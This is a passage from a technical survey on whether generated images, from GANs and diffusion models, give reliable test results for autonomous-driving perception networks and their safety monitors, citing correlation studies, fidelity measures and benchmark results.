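For each pair, they measured how much the network's prediction error, confidence and attention differed between the translated image and the real one. The attention measure checks whether the pixels that most influence the output lie on vehicles or on the road. The table shows how strongly each of three scores correlates with the difference in prediction error, given as a range over the three versions of each translator.

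| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Task-tuned score | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

A useful SSIM or PSNR score would have a clearly negative correlation with error, because more similar images should produce smaller errors. Only lane keeping with CycleGAN had this correlation. For vehicle detection with pix2pix, images with higher SSIM and PSNR produced larger errors.

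FID had a correlation of 0.24 with prediction error in vehicle detection and 0.64 in lane keeping. Both correlations are positive, as expected, since a higher FID means less realistic images, but each is based on averages for only six translator versions. With so few points, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with true values between about −0.4 and 0.95.

The task-tuned score did better. Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation network on the classes relevant to each task, then compared the original and translated images only in the areas it labelled as vehicles, or as road for lane keeping. Lower scores are better, so the positive correlations with prediction error are in the right direction, and this was the only score with stable correlations across both tasks and both translators. Even its strongest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in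 prediction error. A version that compared all classes did little better than the standard scores, so the gain came from focusing on the objects the driving network had to find.

However, the gain was largely limited to prediction error. The tuned score's correlation with confidence was between 0.08 and 0.21, and its correlation with attention was mostly in the wrong direction. None of the twelve translator versions brought the network's confidence closer to its value on real images than the untranslated rendering did. In vehicle detection, the most fully trained CycleGAN produced prediction errors that were statistically indistinguishable from those on real photographs, but the confidence gap remained. A team could choose this translator for its realistic prediction errors and still get misleading results for a monitor that uses output confidence.

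Averages over object classes can hide similar discrepancies. In *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma trained the detector YOLOv5 on daytime images from Californian highways, then tested it on real night images and on daytime images that CycleGAN had converted to night scenes. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Class | Real night | Generated night | Objects (real / generated) |
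|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.189 | 0.392 | 2,055 / 996 |
| Trucks and buses | 0.132 | 0.051 | 227 / 180 |
| Motorbikes | 0.294 | 0.119 | 12 / 21 |
| Mean of the classes | 0.205 | 0.188 | 2,294 / 1,197 |

The means are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The detector seemed twice as good at finding cars on generated images as on real ones, and less than half as good at finding trucks. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because the two sets showed different traffic, and they called the results of validation with generated images inconclusive. They saw one realistic error in both sets, where the detector mistook the lower half of a truck for a car.

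The same kind of image was very useful for training. When Xu and colleagues added generated night images to the training set, the detector's precision on real night images rose from 0.205 to 0.445. Images can therefore be useful for training a network for night driving even if they are not reliable for testing it.

### Safety-aware fidelity

If the standard scores say little about a network's behaviour, an obvious alternative is to compare the behaviour itself. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four kinds of fidelity for a single generated image. They compare it with a real image of the same described scene in terms of:

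- **input**, the pixel values
- **latent features**, the network's internal values
- **output**, for example the detected boxes
- **safety**, meaning only those parts of the output that could lead to danger

For the first three kinds, a generated image counts as faithful if some real image of the scene lies within a chosen distance of it. Similar pixels guarantee similar output only if the network is robust, meaning that no pixel change of that size can alter its output by more than the allowed amount. Neural networks generally lack this robustness, which is why attackers can make a network misread an image by changing it imperceptibly.

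Safety-aware fidelity also requires a list of the objects that matter. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking has one vehicle close ahead and another far away, and only the near one matters for safety. If the network misses both vehicles in the real image but only the far one in the generated image, the generated image is not faithful, because it hides a dangerous error. If the network misses the near vehicle in both images, the generated image is faithful, because it reproduces that error. In both cases, it doesn't matter if the distant vehicle is badly drawn.

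To try this out, Cheng and colleagues made three altered versions of each of 90 KITTI photographs. One looked like a CARLA rendering, and a diffusion model with a ControlNet generated the other two from the photograph's edges and depth. They ran three object detectors on all versions and counted every relevant object that a detector found in only one image of a pair, using the object's size in the image as a simple proxy for relevance.

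Counting only relevant objects greatly reduced the number of disagreements for some detectors. With the best filter settings, Faster R-CNN's results for the photographs and their CARLA-style versions disagreed on 462 objects, but on only 215 objects large enough to count as relevant. For SSD300, the number fell only from 117 to 105. The CARLA-style images generally had the fewest disagreements, although that style was not designed to look photographic.

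Cheng and colleagues also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness on each set of images. For one detector, the number of relevant disagreements on the CARLA-style images ranged from 123 with the worst combination to 105 with the best. The best combination differed between detectors and sometimes depended on whether the count included all objects or only the relevant ones. The researchers chose and assessed the settings on the same 90 images, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

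The comparison works only when the generator places objects where they were in the real image. Cheng and colleagues could not control the number or position of vehicles when they generated scenes from text descriptions with DALL·E 3, so they had to compare the overall rate of missed nearby vehicles instead.

Safety-aware fidelity is useful for testing monitors because it preserves the errors a monitor should catch, but it covers only the perception network. A monitor that models the whole image may respond to an oddly smooth sky or a badly drawn distant vehicle, both of which the definition excludes because they do not affect safety.

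### Same output, different evidence

Similar outputs can also rest on different parts of the two images, as Safaei and colleagues found with rendered copies of KITTI photographs. A steering network might turn left in the real image because of a pedestrian and in the generated image because of a road sign. The outputs agree in this scene but might not in the next. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) examines how often the visual evidence behind a decision changes.

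The researchers used 96 pairs of KITTI photographs and their rendered copies from Virtual KITTI 2. Ten image generators, all diffusion models with a ControlNet, produced a new version of each scene from its label map. One generator, the baseline, had been trained only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI images. The other nine also received feedback during training from one of three perception systems with frozen weights: a steering network, the part of the YOLOP network that marks the drivable area, and the part that marks the lane lines.

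The study finds the pixels behind a decision by searching for the smallest change to the image that would alter it:

1. Reduce the system's output to one number *s*. For steering this is the steering value, and for YOLOP it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the road or to a lane line.
2. Set a target that differs from the current output by 0.1.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to approach the target, with penalties for large and for uneven changes. The search takes 80 steps for steering and 60 for YOLOP.
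4. Of all the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the intended change in output, keep the one with the smallest average pixel change.
5. Record how much each pixel changed and average these values over a grid of 16×16 cells. Cells with high values contain the evidence on which the decision depends most.

For an original image *x* and an altered image *x′*, step 3 minimises

$$(s(x') - s_{\text{target}})^2 + w\,\text{mean}\,|x' - x| + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

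where TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *w* and *λ* set the strength of the penalties. The evidence distance between a real and a generated image is the average squared difference between their two grids. It takes about one second per image and system on one graphics processor.

The study first compared image similarity with output agreement. Output agreement measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the system's output on the generated image matches its output on the real photograph. For the drivable area, it is the overlap between the areas the system marks in the two images.

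| Generator | SSIM | Steering agreement | Drivable-area agreement | Lane-line agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Output feedback from steering | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Evidence feedback from steering | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Evidence feedback from drivable area | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

The generator trained with evidence feedback from steering produced visibly broken scenes, with an SSIM of 0.25, but had the highest drivable-area agreement of the ten generators, 0.58. The baseline had an SSIM of 0.59 and the lowest agreement, 0.38, so a team that chose by SSIM would have picked the generator with the lowest agreement. This result does not make the broken images good test data, because overlap can also be high if, for example, the network marks most of the lower half of a broken image as road.

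The SSIM values also measure similarity to the Virtual KITTI rendering that each generator was trained to imitate, whereas output agreement is measured against the real photograph. The result is therefore weaker evidence about SSIM values calculated against real images.

The second comparison correlated output agreement with evidence distance. If similar outputs came from similar evidence, the correlation would be clearly negative. On the original 96 pairs, it was 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 further pairs from two scenes that the generators had not seen in training, the values were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02. Image similarity was also a poor guide to the evidence. On the 60 pairs, the correlation between SSIM and evidence distance was close to zero for steering and lane lines, but −0.41 for the drivable area.

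A correlation near zero could mean that the evidence measure is mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering value from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 test images, the outputs of both copies agreed with those of the original network with a score of 0.66. The first copy's evidence was concentrated in the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its evidence distance from the original network was 2.1 times that of the second copy. The measure can therefore detect a change of evidence that output agreement misses. The researchers could not build a similar test for the two YOLOP systems.

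The results still depend on how the evidence is measured. A repeat of the analysis used a second method, which records how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The two methods agreed well on evidence distances for the drivable area (correlation 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). Rankings of the generators for these last two systems are therefore unreliable. The finding that outputs can agree without the evidence agreeing is most convincing for the drivable area, where evidence distances from both methods correlated only weakly with output agreement.

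The material is also narrow, since the 96 pairs come from three scenes and the 60 further pairs from two, all in the same dataset. Output agreement was low for every generator, so the study provides little evidence about images on which a network behaves almost as it does on photographs. It tested perception networks but no safety monitors.

None of the nine generators trained with feedback about the evidence had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the baseline. Safaei and colleagues' December 2025 paper reported an improvement from a small additional network that adjusted the generator's settings. The new study retrained the ControlNet itself and used a stricter image-matching procedure, and either change could explain the different result.

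A companion paper from October 2026, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), makes such differences easier to interpret by using a segmentation network to sort the evidence into 19 classes, such as road, building and sky. It compared 2,126 KITTI photographs with their Virtual KITTI copies. The steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky in the rendered images than in the photographs, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. In the November study, however, terrain lost importance on average across the three systems and ten generators, so a list of affected objects probably applies only to one generator and one system. The grid is also too coarse for reliable statements about small objects, such as pedestrians.

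### Filtering generated driving videos

A team can rate each video rather than a whole generator, and discard the bad ones. Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang developed an evaluator for this, ADGVE, in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). They inspected more than 500 videos from text-to-video generators, including Sora, Veo 3 and Pika, and sorted the errors into six types.

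| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporal instability | a cyclist's bicycle disappears and returns |
| Physical inaccuracy | a traffic cone melts |
| Unrealistic artefact | the base of a cone floats in the air |
| Behaviour of other road users | a car slides sideways |
| Inconsistent infrastructure | lane arrows contradict each other |
| Impossible movement of the camera car | the car drives over a roundabout island |

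ADGVE scores a video from 0 to 1 by combining the results of an object detector, a tracker, a segmentation network and a set of lane rules with a vision-language model's answers to questions about the video. Xiang and colleagues kept the videos that scored above 0.2, which was roughly half.

They then trained perception programs on equal numbers of frames from either unfiltered or filtered videos, and tested them on other generated videos. For the object detector DETR, filtering raised average precision from 23.5 to 33.2 out of 100. For the tracking program MOTR, it raised the accuracy score from 46.3 to 68.6, but for another tracker, ByteTrack, only from 48.7 to 51.9. Objects that flicker or change shape are especially harmful to tracking, because a tracker has to link the same object across frames.

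A test on real images is more informative. DETR reached an average precision of 42.0 on KITTI when trained only on real images. Adding unfiltered generated videos to the training data lowered this to 39.4, and adding filtered ones raised it to 44.5. The filter thus removed material that harmed training, even though its scores correlated with human quality ratings at only 0.32.

These experiments concern training data. A filter for monitor tests would also need to keep the hazards, and ADGVE could remove some of them. Its questions cover blur, poor exposure, wrong-way driving and vehicles that cross solid lines. These are usually faults in an ordinary training video, but a monitor test may include them on purpose. FID can cause the same problem if a team discards the images that raise the distance to ordinary driving. In both cases, the remaining test set may look more realistic because it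 contains fewer hazards.

### What a fidelity measure for monitors would have to compare

A fidelity measure for monitors would have to start with the monitor's score. For paired images of the same scene, testers can subtract the real image's score from the generated image's score. They also need to know whether each image raises an alarm and whether the perception network is right, because an alarm is justified only when there is an error to detect. The invented pairs below show why all three matter. They use an alarm threshold of 0.5 and assume the monitor is meant to detect network errors.

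| Pair | Real image | Generated image | Score difference | Result on real image | Result on generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | network wrong, score 0.70 | network wrong, score 0.95 | +0.25 | error caught | error caught |
| 2 | network wrong, score 0.55 | network wrong, score 0.45 | −0.10 | error caught | error missed |
| 3 | network wrong, score 0.60 | network right, score 0.60 | 0 | error caught | false alarm |
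| 4 | network right, score 0.20 | network right, score 0.45 | +0.25 | no alarm needed | no alarm needed |

The largest score differences, in pairs 1 and 4, do not affect the result at this threshold. In pair 2, a small difference turns a caught error into a missed one. In pair 3, the monitor gives both images the same score, but the generated image does not cause the network's error, so its alarm is false. The measure should therefore report the score differences and the changed results separately, for normal scenes and for hazards.

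The search for decisive pixels could also be applied to the monitor. The software would look for the smallest image change that brings the monitor score below the alarm threshold, rather than one that alters the network's output. If the changes for real fog concentrate on the distant road, where the fog hides most, but those for generated fog form a fine texture over the whole image, the monitor is probably responding to traces of the generator. Researchers do not appear to have tried this with a driving monitor yet.

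Testers also need a limit on how much scores may differ, because two real images of the same scene rarely get the same score. Safaei and colleagues (December 2025) suggest deriving such limits from matched pairs of real images, for example by taking the difference that 95% of the pairs stay below. For a monitor, a team could drive the same route twice in similar conditions and compare the scores from matching positions. A generated image whose score differs from its real counterpart's by more than this limit would need an explanation.

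A team would need to test the fidelity measure before using it to select generators. They could repeat the experiment by Lambertenghi and Stocco, replacing the network's prediction error with a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and check whether generators with better fidelity values give rates closer to those measured on real images. This would require real images of the hazard, and considerably more than six generators to estimate the correlation precisely enough to be useful.

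## Still-image tests that agreed with real data

The most favourable evidence for generated test images comes from studies that tested the same networks on both generated and real images. If the networks that do well on one set also do well on the other, a team can choose a network without filming the hazard. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 perception networks this way, first in unfamiliar weather and places and then on roads with unknown objects.

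### Forty networks in generated weather

All 40 networks perform segmentation, assigning every pixel a class such as road, car or person. They range from a small network for mobile devices to large transformers. Their only driving data came from Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street photographs, mostly from German cities.

The test images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. The researchers trained a ControlNet on Cityscapes photographs, their label maps and automatically written captions.
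2. They took a label map and caption from the Cityscapes validation set, which the networks had not seen in training, and added a phrase such as "in fog" or "in snow" to the caption.
3. Stable Diffusion generated an image from the map and the caption in 25 denoising steps.
4. Each network segmented the image, and the original label map served as the correct answer.

This process used no real hazard images, except any among the web images used to train Stable Diffusion. A team could therefore apply it to conditions they have never filmed.

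The researchers tested the networks on real images from ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, and from the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD). They gave each network an overlap score. For each class, they divided the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the network's output and the label by the number that belong to it in at least one of them, then averaged the results over all classes.

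The table shows how strongly the 40 scores on real images correlate with the scores on three kinds of test image. The first kind, ordinary Cityscapes photographs, is a free baseline. The last column is for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| Real condition | Ordinary photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
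| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For rain, snow and night, the generated images predicted the real scores much better than the ordinary photographs did. For fog and India, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted them no better than photographs the team already owned, and only SDXL images did better.

A correlation *r* is easier to judge when converted into agreement about pairs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of network pairs that both tests put in the same order is

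$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 82% of pairs in the right order for a correlation of 0.85 and 63% for 0.39, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs in the wrong order at 0.85 would mostly have similar scores, so the test is better at removing weak candidates than at choosing between two good ones. Loiseau and colleagues recommend it as an initial filter before tests on real data.

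With 40 independent networks, a measured correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with true values between about 0.73 and 0.92. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are closely related. For example, eight are versions of the SegFormer design.

### Image size, image number and class

SDXL's better results for fog and India may come partly from larger images and differences in the ControlNets. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 images measured 512×512 pixels and the SDXL images 1024×1024, the full height of a Cityscapes photograph, so a distant pedestrian was twice as many pixels tall in the SDXL images. The two ControlNets also differed in training length and in how strongly the label map guided the image. The researchers did not report repeating the test with the SDXL images shrunk to 512×512 pixels, which would separate the effect of image size from the other differences.

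Other ways of making the images gave mixed results. A GAN trained on real images of the target conditions reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.84. A fog filter that uses distances reached 0.82, better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simpler fog filter reached only 0.70, which made the test less informative than using photographs without any fog, which reached 0.78.

Loiseau and colleagues also tested sets of up to about 2,000 generated images and found that the correlations stabilised at around 500. The Cityscapes validation set contains 500 labelled scenes, so larger sets had to reuse the same street layouts, which may partly explain why they added little.

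The figure of 500 applies to ranking networks by an average over many pixels, and it is too small for measuring rare misses. If a monitor missed 10 of 500 hazards, its measured miss rate would be 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%.

The average over classes also hides weaker correlations for some of them. Across the four weather and lighting conditions, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.78 for cars, 0.52 to 0.72 for pedestrians, and 0.27 to 0.55 for riders, such as cyclists. A team that cares most about cyclists would get much less guidance from these images than the overall figures suggest.

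### Good rankings with wrong scores

The scores themselves transferred less well than their order. Loiseau and colleagues give the snow results for four of the networks, as overlap scores out of 100:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

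Results on the generated snow ranked all four networks in the right order, while results on the ordinary photographs ranked SETR third. However, the generated images made snow look harder than it was. The error was about 2 points for the weakest network and 15 for the strongest, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

At night, the error was in the opposite direction for weak networks, which scored higher on generated images than on real ones. Among seven networks from different design families, the best score on real night images was 3.4 times the worst (40.2 against 11.8). On generated night images, the best score was at most about 1.6 times the score of the network that did worst on real ones. A correction derived from snow would therefore make the night results worse.

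Monitors that use output confidence also depend on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Temperature scaling can improve this match by dividing the network's raw class scores by a chosen number before the last step turns them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the network less confident. Loiseau and colleagues chose these numbers using generated images and tested them on real images. The match improved for all 40 networks in rain, 38 in snow, 37 in fog, 36 at night and 29 on Indian roads. Choosing the numbers using real images improved the match more.

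When the researchers used generated images of many places and weather conditions but left out rain, the match on real rain still improved for all 40 networks. The networks are probably overconfident on most unfamiliar images, so any unfamiliar images help correct them. The improvement is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that the generated rain resembled real rain closely enough to set an alarm threshold.

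### Unknown objects painted into street scenes

For the second part of the study, Loiseau and colleagues painted objects into Cityscapes photographs. They chose 42 kinds of object for which the networks had no class, including armchairs, bathtubs, elephants and refrigerators. The software worked as follows:

1. It chose a square at random in the lower three quarters of the photograph, with sides between a quarter and half of the image height.
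2. It cut out a region 1.5 times as wide and high, so that the square had some of the street around it, and resized this region to 512×512 pixels.
3. It replaced the inner square with noise, and Stable Diffusion drew the object there from a prompt such as "A photo of an elephant". The surroundings stayed unchanged to guide the drawing.
4. A separate segmentation program found the object's outline, which became the label.
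5. The software pasted the region back, added some noise and removed it again with the diffusion model, which smoothed the visible edges of the square.

The squares were 256 to 512 pixels high in the full photograph, so the test covers large objects close to the car and provides no evidence about distant or small debris.

The researchers turned each network into a simple monitor with two scores for every pixel. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. If *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*,

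$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

High entropy counts as suspicious. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09.

The second score, MaxLogit, is the largest raw class score before the network converts the scores into probabilities, and a low value counts as suspicious. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 produce the same probabilities as 5, 0 and 0, and therefore the same entropy, but MaxLogit is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, which reflects the stronger evidence for the top class in the first case.

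The real comparison images came from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of photographs with unusual objects on or near roads. Loiseau and colleagues used the part with objects about as large as their painted ones. They measured how well each network's scores separated the objects from the rest of the scene, using AUROC, FPR95 and two variants of average precision.

The researchers picked 656 of the full set's 23,040 images by hand, leaving out those with incomplete animals or clashing colours. On the 656 images, the correlation with the real results was around 0.8 for most measures with both scores, and it was somewhat weaker on the full set. The average entropy inside the objects correlated at 0.94 for both sets, which suggests that the poor images mainly affected how well the object stood out from its surroundings.

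These results come from two scoring rules applied to 40 networks. They support using painted objects to decide which network gives more useful confidence scores, but they give weaker support for using such objects to choose between different kinds of monitor, such as an autoencoder and an activation monitor.

Loiseau and colleagues also checked whether the networks were reacting to traces of the generator. They used the same model to add ordinary cars to the photographs, which fills the generated-normal cell of the four-cell control. The networks responded to these cars much as they did to real cars, and very differently from how they responded to unknown objects. This makes it unlikely that the entropy scores were just a reaction to inpainting. Monitors that read pixels or internal values are probably more sensitive to generator traces, so they would need their own check.

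### Realism in testing and in training

The researchers also used the painted objects to train RbA, an existing detector of unknown objects, and tested it on the real photographs. Hand-picking the images made no clear difference here. FPR95 for the smaller version of RbA fell from 11.8% to 8.1% with the 656 hand-picked images and to 8.2% with the full set. Training on objects cut out of ordinary photographs and pasted into street scenes gave 8.5%, although those pictures look obviously fake.

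A likely reason is that training only has to teach the detector to be less confident about things unlike its known classes. An image of half an elephant can do this, because half an elephant is as unlike a car as a whole one. In a test, however, each flawed image affects the result directly. A colour mismatch may make an object easier for one network to detect but not for another, which changes their ranking for a reason that would not exist on the road.

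*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024), which describes a similar painting method, also recommends that test images be realistic and differ little from the training photographs, because a general change in appearance can interfere with detecting the object. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that generated night images helped in training but gave misleading test results.

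### Results from the BRAVO benchmark

The 656 selected images later became part of BRAVO, a public competition for segmentation networks. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of nearly 100 entries. The competition used real images from ACDC and SegmentMeIfYouCan, as well as four sets of edited Cityscapes photographs. The table shows how strongly the entries' summary scores on each edited set correlate with their scores on the real images.

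| Edited photographs | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow | Real unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Light flares | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Replaced road and pavement | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Painted unknown objects | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Artificial raindrops predicted the results in real fog better than those in real rain, and light flares predicted the real-rain results better than the raindrops did. The high correlations therefore do not show that an artificial effect looks like its real counterpart. Some networks are more robust than others, and almost any disturbance reveals this. However, robustness to weather was almost unrelated to how well networks detected unknown objects, except for a weak correlation with the night images (0.37), so a test of one cannot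 replace a test of the other.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found something similar with simple filters. They also tested Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC. Averaged over 15 filters, scores on the filtered images had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on the real ones. The snow filter reached 0.87 against real snow, but the fog filter reached only 0.35 against real fog, while a filter that overlays a picture of frost reached 0.68. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that filters can reliably replace real images for relative comparisons, though not for every kind of weather. In a test of a monitor for one hazard, such as fog, the correlation for that hazard matters more than the average.

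The correlation of 0.69 for painted objects in BRAVO is lower than the 0.8 from the original study, but the two are not directly comparable. BRAVO's summary score for the painted set combines object detection with the accuracy and confidence of the segmentation, while its score for the real unknown objects includes only detection.

A comparison between real and generated images needs the same measure on both sides, as one Eindhoven team's entries show. The team built five networks on different versions of the pretrained vision model DINOv2, all with the same simple output stage. The five ranked in the same order on real and painted objects. A sixth network, with a more complex output stage, had the team's highest score on the real objects (94.4 out of 100) but only its sixth-highest of seven on the painted ones (64.3). This network was the team's best at detection alone, averaged over both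 sets, so its low score on the painted set probably reflects its poor segmentation confidence.

UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same test images and added a category for networks trained only on synthetic data.

### Newer generators and detectors

No study since 2025 appears to have repeated the full comparison, with dozens of networks, a newer generator and real images of the same hazards. Smaller studies support some of its results.

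In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test &amp; Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used CycleGAN-Turbo, a diffusion-based image translator, to turn daytime photographs from BDD100K into night scenes. They compared two object detectors, one trained only on daytime images and the other on both daytime and night images. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

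| Detector | Real day | Generated night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Trained on day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

The generated images led to the right choice for night driving, and their scores were close to those from real images. The agreement was better than in the older study, but the translator had learned from real night images in the same dataset. A team without real images of its hazard could not train a translator this way. The researchers also found a large general image editor with handwritten prompts unreliable for testing.

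With only two detectors, a random choice would have been right half the time. The agreement is also weak evidence of the images' realism, because the results for the driving detectors hardly changed when Hashemi and colleagues used a translator trained on wildlife photographs instead.

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) used Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to add debris to drone photographs of roads. People checked every image and drew the labels by hand. All four detection systems scored lower on the 200 generated images than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both sets. Repeated random resampling of the images gave no strong evidence that any two systems switched places.

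In the second test, Zhi and colleagues ran four traffic detectors on 446 images from a different generator and 1,610 real drone images. All four scored higher on the generated images. The top detector differed between the two sets, and three of the six pairs of detectors changed order. The sets also showed different scenes, and Zhi and colleagues found that the generated set had too few small objects. They did not calculate the statistical uncertainty for this test, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Still, one successful comparison does not justify trusting generated images for another task.

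In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that images from Loiseau and colleagues' method can depart from the street layout in the label map. To address this, Yin, Li and colleagues' method keeps more information from the original photograph. They report better FID values in fog, rain and snow, but do not test whether their method predicts results on real weather images more accurately.

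Yin and colleagues also measured the effect of the generation process when no edit was intended. They added noise to general photographs, then removed it using the original description as the prompt. Across 13 segmentation networks, the average overlap score fell from 84.4 to 83.2 on one dataset and from 44.6 to 43.9 on another. Editing the weather lowered it to 79.6 and 37.5. Most of the drop therefore came from the edit rather than the diffusion process, although that process could affect a monitor's score more than a network's accuracy.

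Researchers have mostly used newer generated images to train stronger detectors of unknown objects. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) retrains two detectors with 44,500 inserted objects, about 25,000 of them generated by a diffusion model. *ClimaOoD* (2025) provides more than 10,000 generated images in varied weather and reports that training on them improves detection. Neither result shows that tests on generated images rank these detectors correctly.

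### Five monitors with the same error

A perfect correlation is possible even when every measured miss rate is wrong. Suppose a team tests five fog monitors at fixed alarm thresholds, with these invented results:

| Monitor | Misses on generated fog | Misses on real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% |
| B | 5% | 15% |
| C | 9% | 19% |
| D | 14% | 24% |
| E | 20% | 30% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1. Correlation depends on how far each value is from its own column's average, and adding 10 points to every value raises the average by 10 points too, so those distances stay the same.

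The team would correctly choose monitor A. But if its safety case allows at most 5% misses, A and B pass on the generated images, while none of the five monitors passes on the real ones. Among 1,000 foggy frames, A would miss 120 instead of the expected 20. A lower alarm threshold might bring A's miss rate below the limit, with more false alarms, but the team couldn't tell from the generated results that the threshold needs to change.

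If the error were the same for every monitor, testing one on real fog would be enough to correct all five. Hashemi and colleagues found nearly equal errors for two detectors. Replacing the real night images in their mixed day and night test set with generated ones lowered the detectors' scores by 0.024 and 0.026. In Loiseau and colleagues' snow test, however, the error ranged from about 2 to 15 points. A team can find out whether the errors are similar only by testing several monitors on real images.

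Reports should therefore give the size of the error next to the correlation. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) does this for face recognition, giving the ordinary correlation, the rank correlation and the average absolute difference between scores. For the five monitors, both correlations would be 1 and the average difference would be 10 percentage points.

### A camera-health monitor on real bad weather

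A recent monitor shows how the same distinction affects a complete design. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to recognise twelve camera problems, including fog, rain, motion blur, glare and a blocked lens. The training images were KITTI photographs with filters that imitate these problems at a known strength. For each problem *i*, the network estimates a severity *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the estimates into a health index:

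$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{a_i}$$

The exponent *a*ᵢ is larger for more dangerous problems, for example 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. At a severity of 0.3, the index is 0.63 for fog alone, 0.52 for a blocked lens alone, and 0.33 for both together. The monitor raises an alarm when the index falls below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main experiments.

On filtered images, the estimated index differed from the correct value by 0.064 on average. The correct value came from the filter settings and the same formula, so the average error measures how well the network recovers the settings of filters like those it trained on.

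Aher then tested the monitor on DAWN, a collection of real driving images in bad weather, without further training or adjustment. It identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is the average of the accuracies for the separate classes. This is good evidence that the network had learned more than the peculiarities of the filters. The paper's other claims rest on weaker evidence:

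| Claim | Evidence on filtered images | Evidence on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the type of problem | average precision of 0.891 over twelve types | 84.2% balanced accuracy for fog, rain and snow |
| Measures how healthy the camera image is | average error of 0.064 | low values in example images, but no correct values for comparison |
| Warns before an object detector fails | average lead of 0.47 on the severity scale | none |
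| Marks the unreliable parts of the image | good match with the known filter areas | example images only |

The missing evidence in the second row is hard to obtain because real driving datasets rarely record how severe the fog was or how dirty the lens was. Aher acknowledges that the DAWN test therefore cannot calibrate the health index. A foggy image with an index of 0.5 may be correctly identified as foggy, but no measurement confirms that 0.5 is the right value or that 0.8 is a sensible alarm threshold.

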